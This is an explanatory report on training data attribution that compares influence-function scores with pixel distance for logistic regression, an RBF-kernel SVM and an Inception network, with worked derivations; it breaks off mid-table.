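# Are the most influential training images the ones closest to the test image?

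## What influence and distance each measure

An image classifier is a program that learns to label pictures by training on a collection of pictures that already have labels, called the training set. Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a classifier's behaviour back to particular pictures in that set. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and fish correctly labels a new photograph "fish". Some of the training photographs made that answer more likely and others made it less likely. Which ones helped most, and are they also the ones that look most like the new photograph, pixel by pixel?

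For neural networks, the most influential training images are often not the ones closest to the test image. Influence and closeness match much more closely for a kernel classifier, which labels an image by a weighted sum of its similarities to training images, if the similarity depends on pixel distance. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reports both results on the same dog and fish photographs. The paper brought influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to modern image classifiers, and later work on the question starts from its influence score.

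### Leave-one-out retraining

A training point, written z, is an image x together with its label y. A model has parameters θ, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The loss L(z, θ) measures the model's error on one example: it is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over all n training points:

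R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

The most direct way to measure how one training image affected a model's loss on a test image z_test is to delete the training image, retrain the model and compare the loss before and after. This is called leave-one-out retraining. The training image was helpful if the test loss rises without it and harmful if the loss falls. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the procedure to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics in 1982.

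Doing this for every training image takes n + 1 training runs, so Koh and Liang's 1,800 dog and fish photographs would require 1,801. Randomness in training increases the number further. Two runs of the same network on the same data can end with different predictions, and this variation can easily hide the effect of one missing image. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, a single image requires at least on the order of 1/σ² models, where σ is the acceptable standard deviation, so halving σ takes about four times as many runs.

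Measuring influence by deleting one image at a time can also hide the importance of close neighbours. If the training set holds several near copies of an image, deleting one will probably change nothing, although the copies together may matter a great deal. A test image can therefore have a cluster of very close neighbours that each have only a small effect. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to the leave-one-out definition.

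### From retraining to a formula

The influence score estimates the leave-one-out effect without any retraining. It needs two derivatives.

The loss gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) points in the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on z fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss R at θ̂, and it describes the curvature of R. In directions where R curves steeply, even a small change in the parameters greatly increases the loss on the rest of the training set, so the other training points limit movement much more than in directions where R is nearly flat.

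Koh and Liang's derivation then takes three steps.

1. **Upweight the point.** Give z a little extra weight ε in the training objective, so that the new parameters θ̂(ε) minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ).

2. **Find the parameter change.** At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, so ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0. Before the change, ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Write Δ for the small shift from θ̂ to θ̂(ε). To first order the gradient of R after the shift is HΔ, which gives HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and hence Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). The parameters therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) per unit of added weight.

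3. **Apply the chain rule.** The test loss changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the rate at which the parameters move:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, derives the same expression from the implicit function theorem. If H has an inverse, the theorem guarantees that for small enough ε there is exactly one such solution close to the old parameters.

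Each training point has weight 1/n in the average, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/n. The predicted change in test loss is therefore −I/n.

As a toy example, suppose the model is one number θ, the loss on a training number y is ½(θ − y)², and the training set is 100 numbers with an average of 3. The best θ is then 3, the loss gradient on any y is 3 − y, and H equals 1. Let the test number be 4. A training number 6 has the score −(3 − 4)(3 − 6) = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it raises the test loss by 3/100 = 0.03. Removing it and refitting θ actually raises the test loss by 0.0308.

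The same arithmetic shows that influence and closeness are different. A training number of 4 equals the test number but scores only −1, while the more distant 6 scores −3. A training number of 2 is as far from 4 as 6 is, but it scores +1 because it pulls the estimate away from the test number.

The derivation assumes that θ̂ minimizes R exactly, and that R is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Deep networks rarely satisfy these assumptions, and Barez and colleagues report that the original form of the score performs poorly on them. For such cases, Koh and Liang add a small constant to the diagonal of H, which makes the matrix invertible again. This correction is called damping.

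Inverting H directly takes too much computation for a model with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang instead approximate one vector per test image, s_test = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂), and score each training image as −s_test · ∇L(z, θ̂). This score is an inner product, a sum of products of matching entries. A training image is helpful when its loss gradient points broadly the same way as s_test, and the longer that gradient, the more helpful the image.

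### Which sign means helpful

In the formula above, a negative score means that giving a training image more weight lowers the test loss, so the images that helped a prediction most have the most negative scores. The sign convention varies between papers, and some change it partway through.

Koh and Liang use both signs. They define I as above, but their graph for the fish photograph plots −I, so the most helpful training images appear at the positive end. They use −I again in an example about hospital patients. They deliberately removed 20 children from the training data, leaving only four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The resulting model misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, Koh and Liang describe the influences of the three readmitted children in the training data as "very negative". Under the formula's sign, those three would be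 the most helpful patients in the data. Under −I they are the most harmful, which is the meaning the example requires.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) likewise state in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that a positive score means a training point is harmful, but then describe the training images that support a prediction as "positively influential".

Other work uses the opposite sign. Hammoudeh and Lowd define influence as the rise in test loss when a training point is removed, so their formula has no minus sign and gains a factor of 1/n. Helpful points then have positive scores and are called proponents, while harmful ones are called opponents. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) also measures the change on removal, so a negative score there means harmful. Pruthi and colleagues use the same two names in their method TracIn, which adds up how much the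 test loss fell at each training step that used the example. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses these names too.

| Source | What the score measures | Helpful point | Harmful point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, formula; Barez and colleagues | Rate of change of test loss as the point gains weight | Negative | Positive |
| Koh and Liang, fish and hospital examples | The same rate times −1 | Positive | Negative |
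| Hammoudeh and Lowd; *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* | Change in test loss when the point goes away | Positive | Negative |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Fall in test loss over the training steps that use the point | Positive | Negative |

So the "most negatively influential" images are those that most help a prediction in one paper and those that most harm it in another. From here on, this report keeps the sign of Koh and Liang's formula and calls images helpful or harmful to make their effect clear.

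Some methods measure influence on the prediction rather than the loss, so the sign no longer separates helpful training points from harmful ones. In *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026), a study for the Ariel space mission, the sign shows only whether the predicted value goes up or down when a training point is removed. Pruthi and colleagues describe a similar problem with the representer method, which labels training points excitatory or inhibitory according to their effect on the prediction score. Those labels correspond to helpful and harmful only when the model classifies the test image correctly. When the model misclassifies the image, the correspondence reverses, because support for the wrong answer raises the loss.

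"Most influential" is also ambiguous because many papers rank training points by the absolute value of their scores, which puts helpful and harmful ones in the same list. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) gives an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which a network classified a 4 as a 2. Among the ten most influential training images, the harmful ones were 2s that resembled the misclassified digit, and the helpful ones were 4s. A test of whether influential images are close to the test image therefore has to examine helpful and harmful images separately.

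### Pixel distance and nearest neighbours

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. An MNIST digit is a list of 784 numbers. Pixel distance is the Euclidean distance between two such lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries.

d(x, x_test) = ‖x − x_test‖

The nearest neighbour of a test image is the training image at the smallest distance from it. Squared distance, which Koh and Liang plot, ranks the training images in the same order. The calculation ignores labels, so the nearest neighbour of a fish image may well be an image of a dog.

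Distance has a close relation to the inner product, and this allows a direct comparison with the influence formula. Multiplying out the square gives

‖x − x_test‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x_test‖² − 2 x · x_test

where ‖x‖, the norm of an image, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The test image is fixed. If all training images also have the same norm, only the last term varies from one to the next, and the nearest image is the one with the largest inner product x · x_test.

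When images have different norms, inner product and distance can rank them very differently. For example, if a test image has two pixels with values (1, 1), an identical training image has inner product 2 with it and is at distance 0, while a brighter image (3, 3) has inner product 6 but is 2.8 units away. Ranking raw photographs by inner product therefore partly ranks them by brightness.

When the training images have equal norms, both rankings come from inner products. Distance ranks training images by the inner product of their pixels with the test image's pixels, while influence uses the inner product of their loss gradients, with H⁻¹ between them.

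### Why people expect the two to agree

The expectation that the most influential training images are the closest ones comes partly from the way people explain things. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanations that consist of examples, describes a long tradition of case-based reasoning, in which a system handles a new case by retrieving the most similar old one. This tradition assumes that similar inputs tend to produce similar outcomes. In user studies cited in the survey, people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. But an example can convince a user without having done much to shape the model. The survey therefore distinguishes a "similar example", which is close to the test image, from an "influential instance", which is a training point with a large effect on the model's state.

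For some models, the most influential training images are the closest ones. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by a vote among the k closest training images, so deleting any other image doesn't change the vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe work in which Jia and colleagues used such a classifier in place of a neural network to reduce computation, and reported similar leave-one-out rankings for the two. This supports a link between closeness and influence, but the classifier measures distance between features that a pretrained network extracted from the images, not pixel distance.

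Suppose a training image is an exact copy of the test image, with the same label. Their loss gradients are identical, so the influence formula gives −∇LᵀH⁻¹∇L. Under the assumptions of the derivation, this is negative whenever the gradient is not zero, which means the copy lowers the test loss. If the gradient changes smoothly with the pixels, an image that differs very slightly from the test image will lower it almost as much.

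This argument applies only when the labels match and the images are almost identical. In a two-class model with a single output score and logistic loss, a copy with the wrong label has a gradient in exactly the opposite direction and is harmful. Two ordinary photographs of different fish, in different water and at different angles, are usually far apart in pixels, and at such distances smoothness alone doesn't determine which of them helps more. Even when both conditions hold, some distant image may help more than the copy does, as the 6 did in the toy case.

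## Comparing the two rankings in logistic regression

A logistic regression model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Koh and Liang used this model to compare influence with the common practice of looking up a test image's nearest neighbours. For this model, the influence score is a product of four factors, only one of which relates to how close the training image is to the test image.

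### The four factors of the score

Let the two classes have the labels +1 and −1. The weighted pixel total for an image x is θᵀx, and the model gives the label y the probability σ(yθᵀx), where

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)). Its gradient and the Hessian are

∇L(z, θ) = −σ(−yθᵀx) y x

H = (1/n) Σ σ(θᵀxᵢ) σ(−θᵀxᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

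The loss gradient on an image is therefore the image itself, multiplied by a single number. Putting the gradients for the test image and the training image into the general influence formula gives

I(z, z_test) = −y_test y · σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) · σ(−y θᵀx) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x

The product y_test y is +1 when the two labels match and −1 when they differ. Because of the minus sign in front, a training image with the same label as the test image is helpful when x_testᵀH⁻¹x is positive and harmful when it is negative. The reverse is true for a training image of the other class.

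The test loss term, σ(−y_test θᵀx_test), is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the test image. It is the same for every training image, so it scales all the scores without changing their order. It makes them all small when the model is confident in the correct label.

The training loss term, σ(−yθᵀx), is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the training image, and it does change the order. If the model gives one training image's label a probability of 99% and another's 50%, the terms are 0.01 and 0.5, so the poorly fitted image has 50 times the weight. This ratio does not depend on the test image. Koh and Liang point out that, because of this weighting, outliers can dominate the model's parameters.

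Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, prove a more general result that explains the training loss term. For logistic loss and several other common losses, a training point's influence on a prediction equals its residual times the rate at which the prediction changes with that point's label. The residual is the gap between the label and the model's output, and in logistic regression its size is exactly the training loss term. To first order, deleting a training image has the same effect as replacing its label with the probability the model predicts for it. If the model fits the image almost perfectly, the replacement changes almost nothing, however close the image is to the test image.

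Many training images have small residuals. Geertsema and Geertsema trained a small network on 2,000 MNIST digits, and the median probability it gave to a training image's correct label was between 0.92 and 0.93. Half of the images therefore had a residual below about 0.08 on their own class.

The remaining factor is x_testᵀH⁻¹x. Without H⁻¹, it would be the inner product of the two images, which gives the same ranking as pixel distance when the images have equal norm. H⁻¹ changes the weight of each direction in pixel space. H is large in directions where the training images vary a lot, especially images with a predicted probability near 50%, because each image is weighted by σ(θᵀxᵢ)σ(−θᵀxᵢ). H⁻¹ is small in those directions, so a feature that is rare in the training set counts for more than a common one. A single image can move the model further in a rare direction because few other images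 constrain it there.

Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, warned that a fitted logistic regression is extremely sensitive to outlying responses and to extreme points. An outlying response is a label that the model predicts badly, so its training loss term is large. An extreme point has an unusual combination of input values, so its products under H⁻¹ tend to be large. Neither property depends on the distance to a test image.

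### A worked example with four training points

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a trained model. Suppose images have two pixels, whose values may be negative for now. Let θ = (2, 0), and let H⁻¹ be diagonal with entries 5 and 20, so the product of two images' second pixels counts four times as much as the product of their first pixels. The test point is (1, 1) with label +1. Its weighted total is 2, so the test loss term is σ(−2) = 0.1192.

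Take four training points:

| Point | Label | Distance from test point | Training loss term | x_testᵀH⁻¹x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1.2, 1) | +1 | 0.20 | σ(−2.4) = 0.0832 | 5(1.2) + 20(1) = 26 | −0.26 |
| B = (−0.5, 2) | +1 | 1.80 | σ(1) = 0.7311 | 5(−0.5) + 20(2) = 37.5 | −3.27 |
| C = (−1, −1.5) | −1 | 3.20 | σ(−2) = 0.1192 | 5(−1) + 20(−1.5) = −35 | −0.50 |
| D = (1, −1) | +1 | 2.00 | σ(−2) = 0.1192 | 5(1) + 20(−1) = −15 | +0.21 |

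The scores follow by multiplication:

- A: −(+1)(+1) × 0.1192 × 0.0832 × 26 = −0.26
- B: −(+1)(+1) × 0.1192 × 0.7311 × 37.5 = −3.27
- C: −(+1)(−1) × 0.1192 × 0.1192 × (−35) = −0.50
- D: −(+1)(+1) × 0.1192 × 0.1192 × (−15) = +0.21

A is by far the nearest point, but it ranks third in helpfulness. B is nine times as far away and more than twelve times as helpful. Most of that difference in helpfulness comes from the training loss term, because the model gives B's correct label a probability of only 27%, against 92% for A's. Even an exact copy of the test point, with the correct label, would score −0.1192 × 0.1192 × 25 = −0.36, which is less helpful than both B and C.

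C is the most distant of the four and belongs to the other class, yet it helps more than A. In this model the loss depends on x and y only through their product, so flipping the sign of both doesn't change the loss. C therefore has the same effect on training as a point at (1, 1.5) with label +1, which would be only 0.5 away from the test point. Searching by pixel distance misses this match because the distance doesn't depend on labels.

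D has the same label as the test point and is about as far from it as B is, but D is harmful. Its plain inner product with the test point is 1 − 1 = 0, so without H⁻¹ it would have no influence. H⁻¹ gives more weight to the second pixel, where D and the test point have opposite signs, which lowers the product to −15.

### Why non-negative pixels don't remove the effect

C and D both rely on negative pixel values, which ordinary images don't have. A black pixel is 0 and any brighter pixel is positive, so the plain inner product of two images can't be negative. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the test image's label would help or have no effect, and every image of the other class would harm or have no effect.

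H⁻¹ can make the product negative even when every pixel is positive. Take the images (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). Their plain inner product is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Now suppose that

H⁻¹ = [[5, −4], [−4, 5]]

Multiplying this matrix by (0.2, 1) gives (1 − 4, −0.8 + 5) = (−3, 4.2), and the inner product of that with (1, 0.2) is −3 + 0.84 = −2.16. The training image is therefore harmful if it has the same label as the test image and helpful if the labels differ.

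To see where the minus sign comes from, split each image into a part that the two share and a part in which they differ:

(1, 0.2) = 0.6 (1, 1) + 0.4 (1, −1)

(0.2, 1) = 0.6 (1, 1) − 0.4 (1, −1)

The shared part adds 0.72 to the plain inner product and the differing part subtracts 0.32, which leaves 0.4. Inverting this H⁻¹ gives H = (1/9)[[5, 4], [4, 5]], which describes a training set in which the two pixels are usually bright together, so the images vary a great deal along (1, 1) and very little along (1, −1). H⁻¹ leaves the shared part at 0.72 but multiplies the differing part by nine, to −2.88, so the total is −2.16. Two images can overlap in most of their bright pixels and still pull the model in opposite directions, because nearly all the training images share that overlap.

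Real image collections always produce some negative entries in H⁻¹. A two-pixel example shows why. H times H⁻¹ is the identity matrix, which has zeros off its diagonal, so the first row of H times the second column of H⁻¹ must be zero. If both numbers in that row are positive, the column must contain a negative number. *Inferring Multidimensional Rates of Aging from Cross-Sectional Data* (2018) proves, for matrices of any size, that if a matrix and its inverse both have no negative entries, the matrix has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. For H, this would mean that no training image had more than one pixel brighter than black.

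Products can be positive even with negative entries, and a near copy of the test image with the same label still helps. How often the sign flips for images further apart depends on the data.

### Koh and Liang's test on 1s and 7s

Koh and Liang checked this on MNIST by training a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They picked an arbitrary test image, a 7, and computed each training image's influence on it. Then they removed the training loss term, H⁻¹ or both from the formula and plotted the full score against each reduced version. If the removed factors made no difference, the points would lie along a diagonal line. They report similar trends for other test images.

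Without the training loss term, the reduced score greatly overestimated the influence of many training images. Images whose full score was close to zero appeared highly influential. The model already fits these images well, so removing them would hardly change it.

Geertsema and Geertsema show that the score without the training loss term measures, up to sign and scale, how far the test prediction would move if the training image's label changed slightly. This label response can differ greatly from ordinary influence. In their MNIST network, they moved part of a training image's label from its true digit to another one, refitted the network and compared the resulting changes with those predicted by each measure. The label response predicted the changes well, with a median R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average change. Ordinary influence scored −0.20.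 So an image can have almost no influence in the leave-one-out sense, yet it could have mattered a good deal with a different label.

Leaving out H⁻¹ had a more striking effect, making every 7 in the training set appear helpful and every 1 appear harmful, as the argument about non-negative pixels predicts. In the full score, many of the harmful training images were 7s. The labels alone therefore don't show which training images help, even in a linear model with two classes that look fairly different.

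Removing both factors leaves the inner product of the two images, multiplied by the label agreement and the test loss term. Plotted against the influence score, this reduced score strayed far from the diagonal, even though it had the advantage over a nearest-neighbour search of using the labels.

Koh and Liang also print one of the harmful 7s beside the test image, and a person would read both as 7s. Since the labels match, the training image can be harmful only if its product with the test image under H⁻¹ is negative. Training on it then moves the weights so as to lower the probability of "7" for the test image. The two digits may share strokes that are common in the training set but differ in rare ones, which the two-pixel example suggests could have this effect.

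This experiment is good evidence that both factors matter, but it is a less direct test of pixel distance, because Koh and Liang compare influence with the inner product instead of distance. A handwritten 1 usually takes less ink than a 7, so MNIST images have unequal norms, and a ranking by distance would differ somewhat from the one they plotted. They also present the comparison as scatter plots and don't report a correlation coefficient for the two rankings. Neither limitation affects the finding that some 7s are harmful, because it follows from the sign of the full influence score.

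### When the score underestimates an image's effect

The comparison above treats the influence score as the true effect of a training image. This is often reasonable for logistic regression, and Koh and Liang found that the scores closely matched the results of actual retraining on MNIST with all ten digits. The match gets worse when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples each time. The standard score typically underestimated the effect of removing them.

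The error arises because H in the formula still includes the example that is about to go. Removing an image also removes its contribution to H, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts. For a single image in logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins correct this by multiplying the estimated change by 1/(1 − h), where h is the image's leverage:

h = σ(θᵀx) σ(−θᵀx) · xᵀH⁻¹x / n

Geertsema and Geertsema note that Cook and Weisberg's 1982 formula for the effect of deleting a point from an ordinary linear regression already includes the residual and a correction for leverage.

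The leverages of all the training images add up to no more than the number of parameters. In the test on 1s and 7s, the model has 784 pixel weights and MNIST has about 13,000 training images of these digits, so the average leverage is at most about 0.06 and the correction is usually small. The correction can be much larger for the dog and fish photographs, where Rubinstein and Hopkins had 2,048 image features and only 1,800 training examples. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduces the error, and with it the two estimates agreed in Rubinstein and Hopkins's tests on these photographs.

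Leverage depends on the training image and the rest of the training set, but not on the test image. The correction can therefore change which images rank as most influential even though their distances to the test image stay the same. With 100 training points in the worked example, B would have a leverage of 0.16 and its score would go from −3.27 to −3.89. A, with a leverage of 0.02, would stay at about −0.26.

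The correction can also raise the estimated influence of a very close image. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image from a dataset of trucks and cars, added it to the training set with the wrong label, and trained a model. The added image was at distance zero from the test image, and the standard score tended to underestimate how much removing it would change the model's prediction. The corrected score was much more accurate.

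## Comparing the two rankings on photographs: a neural network and a kernel classifier

The logistic regression on 1s and 7s worked directly on pixels, which classifiers for photographs usually don't do. Koh and Liang compared two very different classifiers, a neural network and a kernel classifier, on the same pictures of dogs and fish.

### The dog and fish experiment

The training set held 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Koh and Liang took Inception v3, a neural network that had already been trained, and froze every layer except the top one. The frozen layers turned each photograph into a fixed list of 2,048 numbers, called its features, and training adjusted only the weights that combine them. This amounts to logistic regression on these features instead of on pixels. The network classified 591 of 600 test photographs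 correctly.

The other classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary that leaves a clear gap between the two classes. It compared photographs through an RBF kernel, a similarity that falls off exponentially with squared pixel distance:

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

The constant γ sets how fast the similarity falls.

An SVM normally trains on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s). Here s is the margin, the label (+1 or −1) times the model's output, so a positive margin means a correct classification. The hinge loss falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from there on. A straight line has no curvature, so the Hessian holds no information about how close an image is to the corner at s = 1. Koh and Liang therefore computed influence with a smooth version of the loss:

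SmoothHinge(s, t) = t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)), with t = 0.001

They had tested this substitute on a linear SVM that distinguished 1s from 7s. Scores from the ordinary hinge loss considerably overestimated the actual changes after retraining, while scores from the smooth version had a correlation of 0.95 with those changes.

The comparison used one photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly. It plotted every training image's influence on that photograph against the squared pixel distance between the two images.

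In the SVM, training images far from the test fish had almost no influence. Among the close ones, fish were mostly helpful and dogs mostly harmful. In the Inception network, influence was much less correlated with pixel distance. Both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and some of the images that most helped the network recognise the fish were photographs of dogs. Inception's two most helpful images shared the distinctive markings of a clownfish, while the SVM's two matched the test photograph only superficially.

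### Why the SVM's influence fades with distance

Koh and Liang say they expected the SVM result but don't derive it. It follows from the influence formula in a few steps.

An RBF kernel value is also an inner product. Each image x has a representation φ(x) in a space with infinitely many dimensions, where φ(x) · φ(x′) = k(x, x′). Leaving aside a constant term, the SVM's output is w · φ(x), and training picks the weights w that minimise

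(1/n) Σ Hinge(yᵢ w · φ(xᵢ)) + λ‖w‖²

The last term is the regularisation penalty. Let g be the steepness of the smooth loss at a training image's margin, and c its curvature there. The loss gradient on the image is then −g y φ(x), and the Hessian is

H = 2λI + (1/n) Σ cᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where I in this line is the identity matrix. If the penalty is strong, the first term dominates and H⁻¹ is roughly division by 2λ. The influence score becomes

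I(z, z_test) ≈ −y_test y · g_test · g · k(x, x_test) / 2λ

The steepness values and the kernel are never negative, so the sign of the influence depends only on the labels. A training fish helps the test fish and a training dog harms it. Apart from differences in g, the size of the influence depends on the kernel value, which shrinks quickly with distance. If a training image has a kernel value of 0.5 with the test image, one at twice the distance has 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 and one at three times the distance has 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002.

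Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove a related result that doesn't need a strong penalty. They consider a network whose last layer carries a penalty λ‖Θ‖² on its weights Θ. Once training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, the data and the penalty must balance, which gives

Θ = −(1/2λn) Σ (loss slope at image i) × (features of image i)

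Multiplying the weights by the test image's features gives the network's output as a sum with one term for each training image. Each term, called a representer value, is the training image's loss slope times its feature similarity to the test image, divided by −2λn. The same algebra works for an RBF kernel, with φ(x) as the features. A distant photograph can therefore add almost nothing to the SVM's output for the test fish, however strong or weak the penalty is.

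Influence also depends on how the remaining images respond when one of them goes, and this is where the penalty's strength matters. Koh and Liang found that close fish were "mostly" helpful, and the curvature term in H can explain exceptions. Suppose that a single image x_j sits at the corner of the hinge and no other image has any curvature. Inverting H exactly then replaces the kernel value in the score with

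k(x, x_test) − k(x, x_j) k(x_j, x_test) / (1 + 2λn/c_j)

The smooth loss has a curvature of 1/(4t) = 250 at the corner. With 1,800 training images and λ = 0.005, the penalty Koh and Liang used for their linear SVM, 2λn/c_j is 0.072. If a training fish has a kernel value of 0.3 with the test fish, and both have a kernel value of 0.6 with x_j, the corrected value is 0.3 − 0.36/1.072 ≈ −0.04, so the training fish is slightly harmful. It resembles the test fish only in ways that both resemble x_j, and the loss at x_j already limits how much the model's output can change there.

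The correction doesn't give distant images much influence, because a path from x to x_test through x_j is at least as long as the direct one. By the triangle inequality, the product k(x, x_j) k(x_j, x_test) can't exceed the square root of k(x, x_test). If k(x, x_test) is 0.0001, the product is at most 0.01.

### Near images with almost no influence

Closeness isn't enough for influence even in the SVM. The score contains g, the steepness of the loss at the training image, and for the smooth hinge this is

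g = σ((1 − s)/t)

With t = 0.001, the steepness drops from 0.99995 at a margin of 0.99 to 0.00005 at 1.01. A training fish that the SVM already classifies with a margin well above 1 has almost no influence on any test image, even an identical one, because removing it leaves the boundary where it was. A plot of SVM influence against distance can therefore show close images with scores near zero, but hardly any distant images with large scores.

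The test image's factor, g_test, multiplies every score. If the test fish had a margin of 1.1, g_test would multiply all its scores by about 10⁻⁴⁴. Koh and Liang's test fish was classified correctly, so its margin was above 0, and the margin can't have been much above 1 if its scores were large enough to notice.

Yeh and colleagues found this problem with neural networks. They trained a small network on two widely separated classes of artificial points in a plane. Every training point, including those nearest the boundary, had an influence of exactly zero on their chosen test point. They also examined 1,000 randomly chosen test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For more than 300 of these images, every training image had an influence of exactly zero, and for roughly 200 more, the largest influence was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸.

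These zeros probably come from rounding, because in exact arithmetic a network that outputs probabilities never has a loss slope of zero. When all of a test image's influence scores are zero, there is no most influential training image to compare with its nearest neighbour. Representer values avoid this problem because they measure contributions to the network's output and so don't include the slope of the test loss.

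### Why Inception's influence doesn't follow pixel distance

The score for Inception has the same four factors as the score for the 1s and 7s, but it depends on the pixels only through the features that the frozen layers compute from them. Two photographs with a clownfish in different parts of the frame can be far apart in pixel space and still have similar features.

The opposite is also possible, as Koh and Liang showed with an attack on the same network. They changed the pixels of a training photograph very slightly, in the direction that would most raise the loss on a chosen test photograph, and retrained the top layer. Rounding to the 8-bit values in which computers usually store images would erase the changes. The changes moved the photograph less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about the full average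 distance when measured in features.

For 335 of the 591 test photographs that the network had classified correctly, a tiny change to one of the 1,800 training photographs was enough to reverse the prediction. Changing two training photographs reversed 77% of the 591 predictions, and changing ten reversed all but one. These changes would barely affect a search for nearest neighbours by pixel distance, since moving an image by a tiny amount can't change its distance to any other image by more than that amount. But attacks are designed to find the rare changes that have such an effect, so this one proves that images close in pixels can have very different features but gives little evidence of how often ordinary photographs do.

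The training loss term also weakens the relationship between influence and distance. One training photograph contained both a dog and a fish, and the network's confidence on it was only 77%, while the next lowest was 90%. Its training loss term was therefore 0.23, and no other image's was above 0.10.

Inception's features, like pixel values, are never negative, because they are averages of values that the network has cut off at zero. The helpful dog images must therefore be cases where H⁻¹ reversed the sign, as it did for some of the 7s.

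Koh and Liang add that the model represented these dogs very differently from the test fish, which fits this explanation. Like the two-pixel images earlier, the dog and the fish may share only what nearly all the photographs have in common and lie on opposite sides of the average in some rarer feature. Training on the dog leads the model to associate one end of this feature with dogs and, because there are only two classes, the other end with fish. The dog helps because it is unlike the test image, so a search by feature distance would find it no more easily than a search by pixels.

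Dogs are less likely to be helpful in this way with the SVM. Two very different photographs have an RBF kernel value close to zero, so their representations are almost at right angles. Even if H⁻¹ reverses the sign of the influence, the influence stays small.

### How far the comparison reaches

Koh and Liang show the two plots for a single test fish. They don't say whether other test images gave similar results, and they give no correlation coefficient for either model. The SVM result is still safe to generalise because it follows from the form of the kernel. The Inception result depends more on the data. Under the formula, distant images and images of the other class can help, but how many of them rank near the top could vary a lot between test images.

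The two models also differ in two ways at once, since the SVM applies an RBF kernel to raw pixels and Inception uses a plain inner product of learned features. Testing an SVM with an RBF kernel on Inception's features would help to separate these differences. By the derivation above, a training image's influence on that SVM would fade with feature distance, and pixel distance would matter only as far as it correlates with feature distance. So the close match between influence and pixel distance comes from giving the kernel raw pixels, and shouldn't be expected of kernel classifiers in general.

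The experiment also measures only the influence that a training photograph has through the network's top layer. Inception's other layers were trained earlier and then frozen, and its standard weights come from training on ImageNet, the source of the dog and fish photographs. Some of these photographs may therefore have helped shape the frozen layers' features, an effect that the influence scores leave out.

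### CIFAR-10 and networks with every layer trained

Yeh and colleagues made a similar plot for VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, using photographs from CIFAR-10. They plotted the Euclidean distance of training images from a test image against their influence on it. Influence separated the classes, with dogs helpful and horses harmful, but distance didn't, because images of the same class as the test image could be far from it.

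This looks tidier than Koh and Liang's Inception plot, in which both classes appeared on both sides. The number of classes may be part of the reason. In a network with ten classes, each image has an error for every class, which is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. If we leave out H, a training image's influence through the last layer is minus the inner product of its errors and the test image's errors, multiplied by the inner product of their features.

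Suppose the network gives a test dog a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse". Its errors are −0.1 for dog and +0.1 for horse. Now compare three training images:

| Training image | Predicted probabilities | Errors (dog, horse) | Inner product with test errors | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dog 0.9, horse 0.1 | −0.1, +0.1 | +0.02 | Helpful |
| Horse | horse 0.9, dog 0.1 | +0.1, −0.1 | −0.02 | Harmful |
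| Ship | ship 0.9, aeroplane 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0 | None |

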